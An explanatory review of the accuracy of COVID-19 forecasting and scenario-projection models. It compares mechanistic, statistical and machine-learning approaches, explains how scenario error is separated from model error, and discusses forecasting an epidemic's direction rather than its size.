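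The claim rests on a short record. The death counts end on 17 May 2021, so only forecasts made by late December 2020 could be checked at 20 weeks. The first forecasts date from early May 2020, so all 20-week outcomes fall between September 2020 and May 2021. That period contains a single large winter wave, which hit most states at around the same time. Rahmandad and colleagues warn that a model that got the autumn peak right may have been lucky. The apparent value of the weather effect at long lead times comes from the same winter.

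SEIRb's developers also built it after the period they tested it on. At each forecast date they gave it only data up to the day before, and they used weather estimates that had been public since May 2020. But they already knew that the epidemic had come in waves, that people had reacted to deaths, and that the winter had been bad. They acknowledge that this hindsight probably helped.

The SEIRb results also don't cover later changes in the epidemic. The model leaves out vaccination, loss of immunity and variants, and the data stop before Delta spread in the United States. The link between deaths and behavior, which is central to the model, could also have weakened, since people who are vaccinated or tired of restrictions may react less to the same number of deaths. Rahmandad and colleagues say the model may need more detail for later periods.

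A flat line is also a fairly weak baseline at 20 weeks. If deaths keep returning to a middle level, a forecast should predict a fall from a peak and a rise from a trough, which a flat forecast never does. A forecast that drifts back to the average of past deaths would be a stricter test of whether the equations improve accuracy. The best models' advantage over the flat forecast stopped growing after 12 weeks, so part of it may come from predicting this return to the middle level.

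The study is good evidence that a forecaster should expect people to react, but much weaker evidence that a health department could have relied on a 20-week forecast.

### How UMass-MechBayes lets transmission vary

UMass-MechBayes, one of the best models in the US hub, has no such feedback. It estimates how transmission has changed so far and then assumes that it will stop changing. Gibson and colleagues describe the method, which works separately for each state:

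1. The model moves people through the SEIR compartments one day at a time, with a different transmission rate β for each day. People who will die leave the infectious compartment for a waiting compartment, where they spend about 25 days on average.
2. From one day to the next, the logarithm of β takes a random step with a standard deviation of 0.2, so a typical daily change is about 20%. No lockdown dates or mobility data enter the model.
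3. The share of infections that testing detects starts at around 30% and also takes a random step each day.
4. A Bayesian fitting method draws 1,000 histories of transmission and detection that are compatible with both the case counts and the death counts.
5. For each history, the model sets future transmission to the average of the last ten days and runs the equations forward for four weeks. The spread of the 1,000 runs, together with random variation in reporting, gives the forecast's intervals.

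The team averages over ten days because the last day's estimate can jump when one odd count arrives.

In the model's real-time forecasts from May to October 2020, 94.8% of outcomes fell inside its 95% intervals, although holding transmission constant should make intervals too narrow as the lead time grows. This is probably because the large daily steps leave a lot of uncertainty about recent transmission, which widens the forecast from the start, and because deaths lag infections. With the average delays the team assumed and a steady number of infections, 91% of the deaths seven days ahead and 42% of those 28 days ahead are among people who are already infected. The same method would be riskier for cases, or for deaths at eight weeks.

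The model's average error rose from 21.7 deaths at one week to 45.5 at four, while the flat baseline's rose from 30.6 to 63.0. The model's error was 29% below the baseline's at one week and 28% below at four. Gibson and colleagues describe the improvement as larger at longer lead times, which is true of the number of deaths but not of the proportion. The trend also depends on how the errors are averaged. In their regression on the log scale, which gives small states more weight, the advantage fell from roughly 42% at one week to 14% at four.

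Flexible transmission also makes the model too sensitive to faulty data. On 25 June 2020, New Jersey added nearly 1,600 probable COVID-19 deaths to its count, which the model would have fitted as a surge. The team checked for such events every week and spread the extra deaths over earlier dates by hand, so the model's good record is partly due to their work. Even with these checks, a four-week forecast for Florida in late July 2020 was 2,861 deaths too high, because the model extrapolated rapid growth that soon slowed.

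Gibson and colleagues also removed parts of the model and reran it on past data. The full version had an average error of 27.9 deaths, compared with 37.5 for a version that used only death counts. When they gave the model case counts but assumed that testing always detected the same share of infections, the error rose to 134.7. Testing had expanded greatly since the spring, so this version treated the extra detected cases as extra infections.

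### The European comparison

Sherratt, Grah and colleagues asked in *Relating forecast performance to methodology* whether a model's type affected its forecasts of deaths in 32 European countries. Their extended analysis, *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* (2025), also covers cases. It uses 181,851 predictions from 47 models in the European hub, made between March 2021 and March 2023 for one to four weeks ahead.

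The analysis found little systematic difference in performance between mechanistic, semi-mechanistic, statistical and other models after adjusting for country, date, lead time, whether the epidemic was growing or shrinking, and differences between individual models. Some types had seemed better than others before the adjustment. Models built for a single country did slightly better than those that covered several, but the evidence for this was weak.

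Other comparisons over a few weeks broadly agree. *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023) reports that statistical time-series models did at least as well as mechanistic ones, and that both often predicted too many cases at the peak. In *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues (2024) scored four-week case forecasts in the US hub and found that no model type was best across the pandemic's waves. Like Lopez and colleagues, they found that about two-thirds of the models did worse than a forecast of no change, and a third did worse even than a straight-line extrapolation.

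Such results arise partly because the model types are hard to tell apart. *The Variations of SIkJalpha Model for COVID-19 Forecasting and Scenario Projections* (2022) describes one of the hub's leading models as a combination of mechanistic and statistical methods, and proves that the model's basic form can approximate a class of epidemic models. Chharia and colleagues list it as an ensemble, along with the hub's flat baseline. They list JHUAPL-Bucky, which tracks compartments in many connected places, as a hybrid. If some labels are wrong or arbitrary, real differences between types will look smaller than they are.

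The number of models also limits what such comparisons can detect. Suppose ten mechanistic and ten statistical models forecast the same targets, and that errors typically vary by 30% between models for reasons unrelated to their type. The average error of one type would have to be about 30% higher than the other's to be distinguishable from chance, however many forecasts each model made, so a difference of 10% or 15% could easily go unnoticed. The European analysis lists the small number of independent models among its limitations.

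The European and American findings do not conflict about long lead times. The reversal that Rahmandad and colleagues found begins at four to five weeks, and the European hub collected no forecasts beyond four weeks, so its data can neither confirm nor contradict the advantage of compartmental models at eight or twelve weeks.

The American and European studies disagree somewhat at one to four weeks. The American study found that statistical models did better than compartmental models that did not use resetting. The European categories did not separate models by resetting, so good and bad compartmental models may have offset each other. The European data also begin almost a year later, when teams had had time to drop methods that failed in 2020. The American study includes hundreds of thousands of forecasts from 61 models, so a few poor teams can produce a statistically significant difference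 between types. For forecasts of up to four weeks, a health department would learn more from a model's own record than from its type.

### Machine learning inside an SEIR model

If the rule for future transmission matters more than the compartments do, a model can keep the compartments and learn the rule from data. *A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19* (Arık, Shor and colleagues, 2021) describes a model built this way at Google. It added compartments for undetected infections and hospital patients to an SEIR model, and used machine learning to set the rates of flow between compartments from data on mobility, weather, restrictions, internet searches and other factors. The team published 28-day forecasts every day for eight weeks, so they could not adjust them afterwards.

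| Total over the next 28 days | Average error |
|---|---|
| New deaths, United States | 7.1% |
| New cases, United States | 18.6% |
| New deaths, average US state | 24.2% |
| New cases, average US state | 37.8% |
| New deaths, Japan | 28.8% |
| New cases, Japan | 26.7% |

Errors in different weeks can cancel out in these totals, so the error for the fourth week alone was probably larger. The model's errors for US hospital patients, intensive care and ventilation were between 52% and 66%, but it was the most accurate of nine models at forecasting hospitalizations. For cumulative deaths, it had a smaller error than 32 of the 33 other hub models, but only 13 of the differences were statistically significant. Its rank for cases was lower and less stable.

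Arık and colleagues also measured how much each part of their model contributed. Replacing constant rates with rates learned from all those data reduced the error in cumulative deaths by only 1.6% (±2.9 percentage points), while a training method called partial teacher forcing reduced it by 35%. In ordinary training, a model predicts each day from the true figures for the day before. Partial teacher forcing makes it rely partly on its own earlier predictions, as it must in a real forecast, so it learns to limit errors that would otherwise build up.

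### Neural networks with epidemic equations

A physics-informed neural network is trained to produce curves that satisfy a given set of equations. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* compares forecasts from such a network with those from an ordinary stochastic model, one to four weeks ahead. Both models use the same age-structured SEIR-type equations.

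On two simulated epidemics with constant transmission, the ordinary model and the network both had 72% to 91% less error than the flat baseline, and their advantage generally grew with lead time. In the slower epidemic, the ordinary model's weighted interval score (WIS) was 0.36 times the baseline's at one week and 0.14 times at four weeks, while the network's was 0.51 times and 0.13 times.

On deaths in London's first COVID-19 wave, the network and the ordinary model both did far worse than the baseline. Over all lead times, the network's weighted interval score (WIS) was 2.6 times the baseline's and the ordinary model's was 3.9 times. During the rise and around the peak, they predicted about twice the actual deaths one week ahead and four to seven times the actual deaths three and four weeks ahead. From one to four weeks ahead, the ordinary model's average absolute error relative to the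 baseline's more than doubled, while the network's grew by about a third. Their 90% intervals contained only 44% and 39% of outcomes.

The researchers left out lockdowns and mobility to compare the two methods on equal terms, so the result does not show how well either could do. But it suggests that equations which help when transmission is constant can make a forecast worse than the flat baseline when people react, by a margin that grows with lead time.

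Su, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, describe several other ways in which combinations of neural networks and mechanistic models fail. Neural networks fitted the first fifth of a simulated SIR epidemic almost perfectly, but their forecasts became inaccurate soon afterwards, even with data on every compartment. Adding the SIR equations corrected this, even when only infections were observed. But when immunity wore off and only infections were observed, the forecasts were inaccurate again because the data left the number of susceptible people too uncertain.

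EpiNode splits the past curve into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder, and uses these to control the rates in a compartmental model. In its developers' tests on influenza-like illness in one US region, its typical error over the whole forecast window was 0.0093, compared with 0.0209 for the next best method. It predicted the timing of the main peak to within about a week, while several other methods missed by 28 weeks.

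A competing method that predicts a winter peak 28 weeks too early or too late has probably not captured the seasonal pattern at all. EpiNode repeats that pattern at its usual interval, but the comparison did not include a method that simply repeats the previous season, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the epidemic equations. Su and colleagues do not split the error by lead time in their main comparison, and EpiNode gives no uncertainty intervals.

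### Adding epidemic theory to statistical forecasts

A simpler approach starts from an ordinary statistical forecast and corrects it. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, multiply each forecast by a factor that shrinks as the predicted numbers add up:

corrected forecast = original forecast × e^(−θ × sum of the forecasts so far)

If a statistical model predicts 100, 120, 144 and 173 admissions in the next four weeks and θ is 0.001, the corrected forecasts are 90, 96, 100 and 101, which turns growth of 20% a week into a plateau. The method uses the value of θ that would have worked best on past forecasts. In the simulated example, that value is zero until the first wave slows down, so the correction cannot help predict the first peak of a new disease.

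They applied it afterwards to US hospital admissions, using three standard ways of extrapolating a series. The table gives the reduction in average error.

| | 1 week | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, ARIMA | 3.9% | 12.3% |
| COVID-19, Holt-Winters | 5.7% | 15.2% |
| COVID-19, spline | −2.0% | 11.3% |
| Influenza, ARIMA | 7.7% | 20.9% |
| Influenza, Holt-Winters | 9.6% | 21.2% |
| Influenza, spline | 16.0% | 26.5% |

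The gains were larger at four weeks in every case and came mostly around peaks. The same correction improved the US hub's ensemble, which is hard to beat, by 5.2% overall and by 10.0% before and during peaks.

Gibson, Fox and colleagues derive the factor from the loss of susceptible people in an SIR model. But the sum restarts at each forecast date, so the factor doesn't account for earlier infections. In practice, it weakens growth more when the predicted numbers are high, as public fear also does. The team compared each method only with its own uncorrected version, and a simple rule that weakens every trend might have achieved some of the same gain.

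Forecasters can also use epidemic theory by training models on simulated outbreaks, whose number is limited only by computing time. Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting*, trained neural networks on about 9 million examples from simulated outbreaks, about 2 million from real outbreaks of diseases other than COVID-19, or both. They then tested the networks on COVID-19 cases in US states from June 2020 to December 2022, without training them on any COVID-19 data.

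All eight versions beat the flat baseline. Their relative WIS ranged from 0.63 to 0.77 overall and was no higher than 0.80 at any lead time from one to four weeks. These results compare well with the real-time case forecasts in the US hub, where most teams failed to beat the baseline for states. Networks trained on simulated outbreaks did better than those trained on real ones, and networks trained on both did best. Coverage was close to the stated level at one week but fell below it by four weeks, so training on simulated outbreaks did not eliminate overconfidence at longer lead times.

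The best version also forecast each variant separately and added up the results. At the Omicron peak in New Mexico, the versions given only total cases predicted a plateau or a slight fall, while those given cases by variant correctly predicted a steep drop. But Osthus and colleagues designed the test after the pandemic, when they knew that variants had driven its later waves.

Google researchers have automated the choice of model. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* describes their system, which writes and improves forecasting programs and selects them for performance, whatever their structure. The researchers tested it on COVID-19 hospital admissions for the current week and the next three, in the format of the US hub. The test was retrospective and used data available on 1 May 2025, when health authorities had had more time to correct earlier counts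 than they would have had for real-time forecasts. The hub's leading models at that time included a time-series regression, a machine-learning method based on decision trees, and an epidemic model that estimates R.

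## Projections months ahead under stated scenarios

A health department planning in June for the coming winter would need a forecast that allows for every new variant, vaccination campaign and policy change in between. Nobody has a reliable way to assign probabilities to these events, and the unconditional 20-week forecasts in the US hub are weak evidence that forecasters can do without such probabilities. For projections months ahead, modellers therefore usually choose sets of assumptions about these events and compute what would follow from each. This also helps readers whose own decisions are among the unknowns. For example, a committee deciding whether to recommend a vaccine wants to compare what would happen with and without the recommendation, which it can't do with a forecast that guesses its decision.

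The drawback of scenario projections is that at most one scenario comes true, and usually none does exactly. When a projection is wrong, either the scenario did not happen or the model was wrong about what would happen under it.

### Separating scenario error from model error

Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, split the gap between a projection and the outcome into two parts:

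projection − outcome = model error + scenario error

Model error is the projection minus what would have happened under the scenario, and scenario error is that hypothetical outcome minus what did happen.

Suppose a disease has an R0 of 2.5, and a vaccine given before the outbreak protects completely. The modellers wrongly believe that R0 is 3. They project the share of the population that will catch the disease if 30% of people take the vaccine and if 50% do. In the end, 40% take it. The final-size equation, with vaccinated people removed from the susceptible group, gives these figures:

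| | 30% vaccinated | 50% vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Projected share infected | 57.5% | 29.1% |
| True share under that scenario | 49.9% | 18.6% |
| Actual outcome (40% vaccinated) | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Model error (percentage points) | +7.6 | +10.5 |
| Scenario error | +14.9 | −16.4 |
| Apparent error | +22.5 | −5.9 |

The projection for 50% vaccine uptake looks fairly good, at only 5.9 points too low, but the model behind it was 10.5 points too high. Fewer people took the vaccine than the scenario assumed, which caused an error of 16.4 points in the opposite direction. Howerton and Lessler suggest adding the two errors without their signs, which gives 26.9 points.

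Nobody can observe the second row of the table outside an invented example. Howerton and Lessler compare three ways to evaluate projections without it. The simplest is to score only the scenario closest to what happened and treat the remaining scenario error as negligible. Evaluators can also rerun each model with the actual conditions in many places, measure its errors, and estimate how they vary with vaccination coverage. Or they can use the differences between places to estimate what the outcome would have been at 30% or 50% coverage, and compare the original projections with those estimates.

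Howerton and Lessler tried all three methods on simulated SIR epidemics in 50 places, where they knew the right answer. Scoring the scenario closest to what happened gave biased estimates of model error. Rerunning the models recovered the distribution of errors in 14 of 20 tests, and estimating the missing outcomes did so in 10. Howerton and Lessler still generally prefer estimating the outcomes, because modellers who rerun a model after the event may be tempted to use what they have since learned. These tests were easy because the data were perfect and the models had roughly the right structure.

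### The US Scenario Modeling Hub

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, founded in December 2020, asks several teams to project outcomes under the same scenarios. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) covers its work from February 2021 to November 2022. In that time the hub ran 16 rounds, published 14 of them, and produced nearly 1.8 million projections. Four to nine teams took part in each round, most using compartmental models, and projected weekly cases, hospitalizations and deaths 12 to 52 weeks ahead. Nearly every round used four scenarios, made by combining two levels of one uncertainty, such as vaccine uptake, with two levels of another, such as how easily a variant spreads.

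The hub tried to choose pairs of assumptions that fell on either side of the eventual value, and it succeeded for 14 of the 19 pairs that Howerton and colleagues could check. New variants were a bigger problem. In 7 of the 14 published rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant before the projections ended. Omicron arrived so quickly that the hub never published round 10.

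Howerton and colleagues report that scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks (median 16) before an unanticipated variant became dominant. The average apparently includes rounds that no such variant interrupted. The first four rounds lasted 13, 22, 16 and 13 weeks, and the fifth, from May 2021, lasted less than two months before Delta became dominant. Later rounds raise the average partly because their scenarios included hypothetical new variants, which made the scenarios hard to contradict. For scenarios that name particular variants, three to five months is a safer estimate of how long they stay close to reality. Some of that time passed before the results were available, because the hub took an average of five weeks to publish them after fixing the scenarios.

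To measure accuracy, Howerton and colleagues dropped the weeks after an unanticipated variant became dominant and kept the one or two scenarios in each round that were closest to reality. This method, which Howerton and Lessler later advised using only as a last resort, leaves some scenario error in the scores.

| | Cases | Hospitalizations | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals | 79% | 80% | 78% |
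| Same, typical single model | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Ensemble's WIS relative to a flat forecast | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Ensemble's WIS relative to four-week-ahead forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

Even in the weeks when the assumptions held best, outcomes fell outside the 95% intervals about four times as often as they should have. The abstract's description of the coverage as near target levels is too favorable.

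The ensemble's intervals would have been narrower still if the hub had combined models as the forecast hubs do, by averaging the ends of their intervals. Suppose one team projects 100 to 200 deaths and another 500 to 600. The forecast hubs' method gives 300 to 400, a range neither team considers likely. The scenario hub averages the teams' probabilities instead, so the ensemble's interval runs from about 100 to 600 and includes both projections. From the fourth round on, the hub also left out the most extreme values.

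The advantage over the flat forecast is substantial, but two features of the comparison helped the hub. Evaluators chose the closest scenarios after the event, while the flat forecast had only one version. They also gave the flat forecast the intervals of a four-week forecast, even for projections a year long. The hub's ensemble did worse than the flat forecast in at least one round for each outcome. The four-week-ahead forecasts from the US forecast hub were more accurate overall because they used much newer data, but they would not have been available to someone planning months ahead.

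Howerton and colleagues do not give a matching coverage figure for the weeks when the assumptions had failed. They report that leaving those weeks out gave the same or a better score in 64 of 84 comparisons, though shorter lead times explain some of the gain. If the assumptions had been the main problem, the scenarios closest to reality should nearly always have scored best, but they did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the others, errors probably cancelled out, as in the 50% column of the example.

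In the summer of 2021, the scenarios assumed about the right transmissibility for Delta, but model error remained, and the projections missed the timing and size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest this happened because vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast, Delta differed from earlier variants in other ways, and people had relaxed during a quiet early summer. Projections from the two Omicron rounds were far better. Over three months, they were more accurate than even the four-week-ahead forecasts for cases and hospitalizations, possibly because South Africa had already supplied data on the variant and behaviour in the United States stayed fairly stable.

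### England's projections for four to six weeks

From August 2020, modelling groups gave the British government shorter projections, with weekly estimates of hospital admissions, occupied beds and deaths that officials combined into one. Manley, Bayley and colleagues explain in *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* (2024) that the groups had to assume nothing would change except immunity in the population, although they could include expected vaccination rates and school terms. The projections covered four or six weeks because accuracy fell sharply after that.

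Manley and colleagues evaluated the projections for England from November 2021 to December 2022. There were almost no legal restrictions in that period, so policy changes can explain little of the error. The combined projections followed the data well while admissions were steadily rising or falling, and did worst around peaks and troughs. Every model tended to predict too many admissions, especially near the peaks. The coverage of the combined intervals for admissions was closest to the stated level about a week ahead.

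Admissions peaked in January, March, July and October 2022, 12 to 15 weeks apart. A six-week projection covered nearly half a wave, and one that started while admissions were rising would often run past the peak. None of the models reproduced this pattern of waves. In early January 2022, when Omicron made the outlook especially uncertain, the groups shortened their projections to two weeks, but the error for admissions was still the highest of the whole period.

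### When governments change the rules

Restrictions changed much more often in 2020. In *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions reduce the accuracy*, Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023) checked projections they had made that summer to help choose vaccine trial sites from 72 cities and regions. They used Covasim, the program that also produced Béchade and colleagues' simulated outbreaks. Covasim is agent-based rather than compartmental, but it needs the same kind of assumption about future transmission. For each place, they ran one scenario with unchanged restrictions and four with small or moderate changes. They took the lowest and highest central results as their range for cases between 15 September and 31 October.

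Actual cases fell inside the projected range in 27 of the 72 places. They did so in 25 of the 51 places where the team had correctly assumed the direction of the policy change and its timing to within a month, and in 2 of the 21 where it had not. After adjustment for other factors, a correct policy assumption multiplied the odds of success by 15 (95% interval 2 to 209). Policy clearly mattered, but the model still failed in about half of the places where the assumption was right.

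Oddly, the successful projections tended to start from older data, probably because of how the scenarios were designed. Restrictions changed 6 or 10 weeks after the data ended, so older data gave the scenarios more time to spread apart. New York's data ended on 7 July, and its projected range for the share of people testing positive in a month was practically zero to 0.64%. The outcome, 0.18%, fell inside that range, but the range was too wide to be much help in judging whether New York would suit a trial. Data for Paris ended on 24 August, so two of the scenarios didn't change restrictions until after the projection period had ended. The projected range for Paris was 0.41% to 0.52%, and the outcome was 3.70%.

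An SEIR model of Santa Clara County, California, went wrong for a similar reason. It assumed that the county's stay-at-home order would keep reducing contacts by the same amount. Childs, Kain and colleagues built the model in March 2020 and refitted it to deaths week by week in *The impact of long-term non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19* (2021). On 22 April, the estimate of R still ranged from 0.76 to 1.34, which was too wide to show whether the epidemic would grow. By 27 May, the range had narrowed to 0.57–0.71.

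Fits from those five weeks predicted deaths well until the end of June. But the county was easing its restrictions, and cases began to rise in late May. The assumption behind the model's estimate of R was failing by then, even though the estimate was at its most precise. The model used only deaths, which had not yet risen, so it kept predicting that the epidemic would die out.

Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, tested one model with and without information about future policy. In this model, an AI language model estimates which of their usual contacts people would keep under given rules and infection levels, and a compartmental model uses those estimates to project hospital admissions. The team ran the combined model on the French wave of autumn 2020, from 13 weekly starting dates.

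When the model was run on the assumption that the rules would stay the same, its largest errors came from two dates in October, shortly before the second national lockdown. In periods when France tightened its rules, the model overestimated contacts by 11% at one week and 50% at four weeks, compared with its own later estimates. When Mao and colleagues supplied the actual policies, the average error in admissions was 2.8% at one week and 21.7% at four. The error therefore grew almost eightfold even with the policies supplied, about as fast as it would if the growth rate drifted freely. The evidence comes from overlapping forecasts of a single wave, and the language model's training data may have included information about that wave. Mao and colleagues hid the dates and the name of the disease, and found similar results when they revealed them.

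### Whether a conditional projection can be wrong

Critics can reasonably complain that nothing could refute scenario projections, because modellers can take credit for an accurate one and attribute an inaccurate one to conditions that differed from the scenario.

*Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* (Loo, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes projections from nine teams, which the scenario hub published in June 2024 for the year to April 2025. The projections put the main peak between December and mid-January, but the summer wave was larger than the winter one and peaked in mid to late August. The 95% intervals for weekly deaths still contained close to 95% of outcomes. Loo and colleagues count this coverage as support for the projections, but write that any divergence from the outcome does not undermine them. These positions are inconsistent, because if a match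 is evidence for a model, a mismatch under similar conditions must be evidence against it.

Anyone can score a conditional projection once the actual conditions are known, by rerunning the model with them. In the vaccination example, rerunning the faulty model with 40% coverage gives 43.9% infected instead of the true 35.0%, an error of 8.9 percentage points regardless of what the original scenarios assumed. The French test was a real rerun of this kind. Houdroge and colleagues' 26 misses under correct policy assumptions are also evidence against their model, or at least against its assumptions about how well restrictions work.

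This reply doesn't work when nobody has measured the conditions a scenario assumes. Howerton and colleagues could not check the scenario hub's assumptions about restrictions in rounds 3 to 5, or about variants that escape immunity in rounds 13 to 16, so they had to treat all of those assumptions as realistic.

Modellers also have to say in advance which assumptions belong to the scenario. Loo and colleagues attribute the missed summer wave partly to the assumption that the virus would escape immunity at a steady rate, when it did so faster in summer and more slowly in winter. Evaluators could disagree about whether to call that scenario error or model error. Howerton and Lessler recommend writing the evaluation plan while designing the scenarios, so that nobody can choose the more favourable label later.

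### Ranking options and bounding demand

The difference between two scenarios can be more reliable than either projection. In the vaccination example, the faulty model predicts that raising coverage from 30% to 50% would spare 28.4% of the population from infection, when the true figure is 31.3%. The two projections are 7.6 and 10.5 points too high, but most of that error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A mistake about the vaccine's effectiveness would not cancel, because it affects one scenario more than the other.

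In the 2024 round, Loo and colleagues compared no vaccine recommendation, a recommendation for high-risk groups only, and one for everyone aged six months or older. Every team assumed that vaccines protect people, so the widest recommendation was practically certain to come out best, and the useful result was the size of the benefit. If the virus escaped immunity quickly, recommending the vaccine to everyone would prevent 28,000 more hospitalizations than recommending it to high-risk groups alone (95% interval 13,000 to 43,000). Loo and colleagues acknowledge that the projected benefits were probably too large because the models missed the summer wave, which gave many people immunity before the new vaccine arrived in September.

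Models can be more useful when it is not obvious which option would work better. Mao and colleagues compared closing French schools with delaying the end of the second lockdown by a week, two policies that score the same on a standard index of strictness. Their model projected that closing schools would reduce hospital admissions by 11.4% over four weeks, and that the delay would reduce them by 5.3%. France did neither, so the ranking remains untested.

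Absolute numbers are much less stable. *Potential impact of annual vaccination with reformulated COVID-19 vaccines* (Jung, Loo and colleagues, 2024) presents the scenario hub's projections for April 2023 to April 2025. Assuming fast immune escape and no vaccine recommendation, the hub projected 108,000 deaths in the second year. A year later, it projected 62,000 for almost the same twelve months under nearly the same scenario. In both rounds, the projected benefit of vaccination was largest when everyone could have the vaccine.

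Planners can still use the range of scenarios to estimate limits on demand. Jung and colleagues' most pessimistic scenario put the first winter's peak at 42,000 hospitalizations a week, with a 90% interval from 18,000 to 105,000. The first Omicron wave had peaked at about 150,000 a week in the United States, so a hospital could reasonably have planned for a smaller peak than that. The first influenza round was similarly useful. *Responding to the Return of Influenza in the United States* reports that the round suggested in September 2022 that hospitalizations would exceed those of recent seasons. Projections early in the season showed that, if immunity was low, a peak as high as in the larger pre-pandemic years was plausible.

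Such limits are often too wide for detailed planning. For the 2024–25 scenario with fast immune escape and a vaccine recommendation for everyone, the 95% interval for deaths ran from 17,000 to 98,000. The hub's 95% intervals also contained only about 80% of outcomes, so the limits are less reliable than they appear. Howerton and colleagues did not test whether a state that planned for the worst scenario would have had too many or too few hospital beds.

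## Predicting the direction of an epidemic instead of its size

The direction of an epidemic is easier to predict than its size, but how much easier depends on how the forecaster defines "rising". When a forecast misses the number of patients by a wide margin, its defenders often reply that it still got the trend right. A hospital that can't plan around a very wide range of admissions might still want to know whether to expect more or fewer patients than now.

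### Three meanings of "rising"

A forecaster who calls an epidemic "growing" could mean any of these:

- Infections are rising now.
- Infections will be higher in four weeks than they are today.
- Infections will still be rising in four weeks.

Suppose there are 100 infections a day and the number is climbing. It reaches 150 after two weeks and falls back to 120 after four. A four-week forecast of an upward trend could be counted as right, because infections are higher than on the day of the forecast, or as wrong, because they are no longer rising.

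The three statements also have different probabilities. Suppose a modeller estimates that infections are growing by 0.02 a day, with a standard error of 0.01, and that the growth rate drifts as a random walk with a daily step of 0.005. (For the SEIR disease in the earlier examples, this growth rate means an R of about 1.17.)

The estimated growth rate is two standard errors above zero, so there is a 98% chance that infections are rising now. Over 28 days, the logarithm of infections should increase by 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.51 that comes partly from uncertainty in the starting growth rate and partly from drift. There is therefore an 86% chance that infections will be higher on day 28 than today. They will still be rising on that day only if the growth rate is above zero. The chance of that is 76%, because drift will have increased the growth rate's standard deviation from 0.01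 to 0.028.

| Lead time | Higher than today | Still rising | 95% band for infections, as a multiple of today's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 94% | 89% | 0.97 to 1.4 |
| 2 weeks | 91% | 83% | 0.88 to 2.0 |
| 4 weeks | 86% | 76% | 0.64 to 4.8 |
| 8 weeks | 80% | 70% | 0.22 to 42 |

In this example, the direction forecast stays useful for longer than the size forecast. At four weeks, the top of the band is more than seven times the bottom, which is too wide a range to help much with ordering beds, but an 86% chance of more infections than today is still informative. Both probabilities of a rise also fall toward 50% as lead time increases.

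If caution and immunity pull the growth rate back toward zero, the size of the epidemic becomes easier to predict but its future direction becomes harder to predict. When the growth rate moves 63% of the way to zero every two weeks, the four-week band narrows to about 0.8 to 2.1. The chance that infections will be higher than today falls only slightly, to about 82%, but the chance that they will still be rising drops to 58%.

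When R is close to 1, even the present direction is uncertain. If the estimated growth rate is 0.005 a day (an R of about 1.04) and nothing else changes, the three probabilities are 69%, 61% and 57%. Spain was in a similar position in late March 2020, when Castro and colleagues estimated only a 26% chance that the first lockdown would produce a peak.

### Estimating whether infections are rising now

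A claim that infections are rising now is partly a forecast. CDC's *Behind the Model* explains how the agency estimates R every week from emergency department visits. For COVID-19, a visit comes about eight days after infection on average, so most people infected today who will need one have not yet made it. CDC therefore forecasts visits for the next two weeks, shifts the curve back by the average delay, and calculates R from the result. An error in the forecast of visits causes an error in the estimate of current R.

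CDC then labels each place by the probability that R is above 1. Infections are "growing" if that probability is over 90%, "likely growing" from 75% to 90%, and "not changing" from 25% to 75%, with matching labels for declines. The labels describe how confident CDC is in the direction of change, not how fast infections are changing. A growth rate of 0.002 a day with a standard error of 0.001 counts as "growing", although infections would take almost a year to double. A growth rate of 0.02 a day with a standard error of 0.04 counts as "not changing", but "uncertain" would be a better label because the data are compatible with infections doubling every week.

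Nobody can observe R directly, so the CDC checks its model by comparing the predicted number and trend of emergency visits with the final counts.

### Direction in the US case forecasts

Lopez and colleagues also examined the direction of the US hub's case forecasts, which had scored poorly on size. They compared each forecast's 50% interval with the last reported count. They classed the forecast as rising if the whole interval was above that count, falling if it was all below, and stable or uncertain otherwise. A rising forecast therefore gave at least a 75% chance of more cases than in the last reported week.

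That 75% was probably too high, because even the best team's 50% intervals contained only 36% of outcomes. If the misses were split evenly above and below the intervals, about 32% of outcomes fell below, and the real chance of a rise could have been as low as 68% for that team.

Lopez and colleagues then compared these classes with the phase of each week being forecast, which they determined from estimates of R for each state. A week was increasing when R had a 90% probability of being above 1, and decreasing when R had a 90% probability of being below 1. Weeks between an increase and a decrease were peaks, and weeks between a decrease and an increase were low points.

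Most forecasts were for stable cases or were uncertain, and only a minority of those for weeks when cases were rising or falling showed a clear direction. Forecasts of a rise were most common for peak weeks, when the rise was about to end. Forecasts of a fall were common for weeks when cases were falling, but also for low points, and some teams often predicted a fall when cases were rising.

Lopez and colleagues interpret the result for peaks as forecasters predicting further growth instead of a peak. That is probably part of the explanation, but their comparison mixes two meanings of "rising". They classified forecasts by whether predicted cases were higher than the last count, and weeks by whether transmission was still high enough for cases to grow. If a state has 100 cases now and will peak at 160 in three weeks, a forecast of 160 for that week is exactly right, yet it counts as a rising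 forecast for a peak week. Similarly, a forecast that cases will fall can be correct for a week when they reach a low point.

The result therefore doesn't prove that the teams had the direction wrong, but a confident forecast of more cases than today gave a health department no warning that the wave was about to turn. Other forecasts were wrong about direction by any definition, such as those that missed the end of rapid growth in Germany in November 2020.

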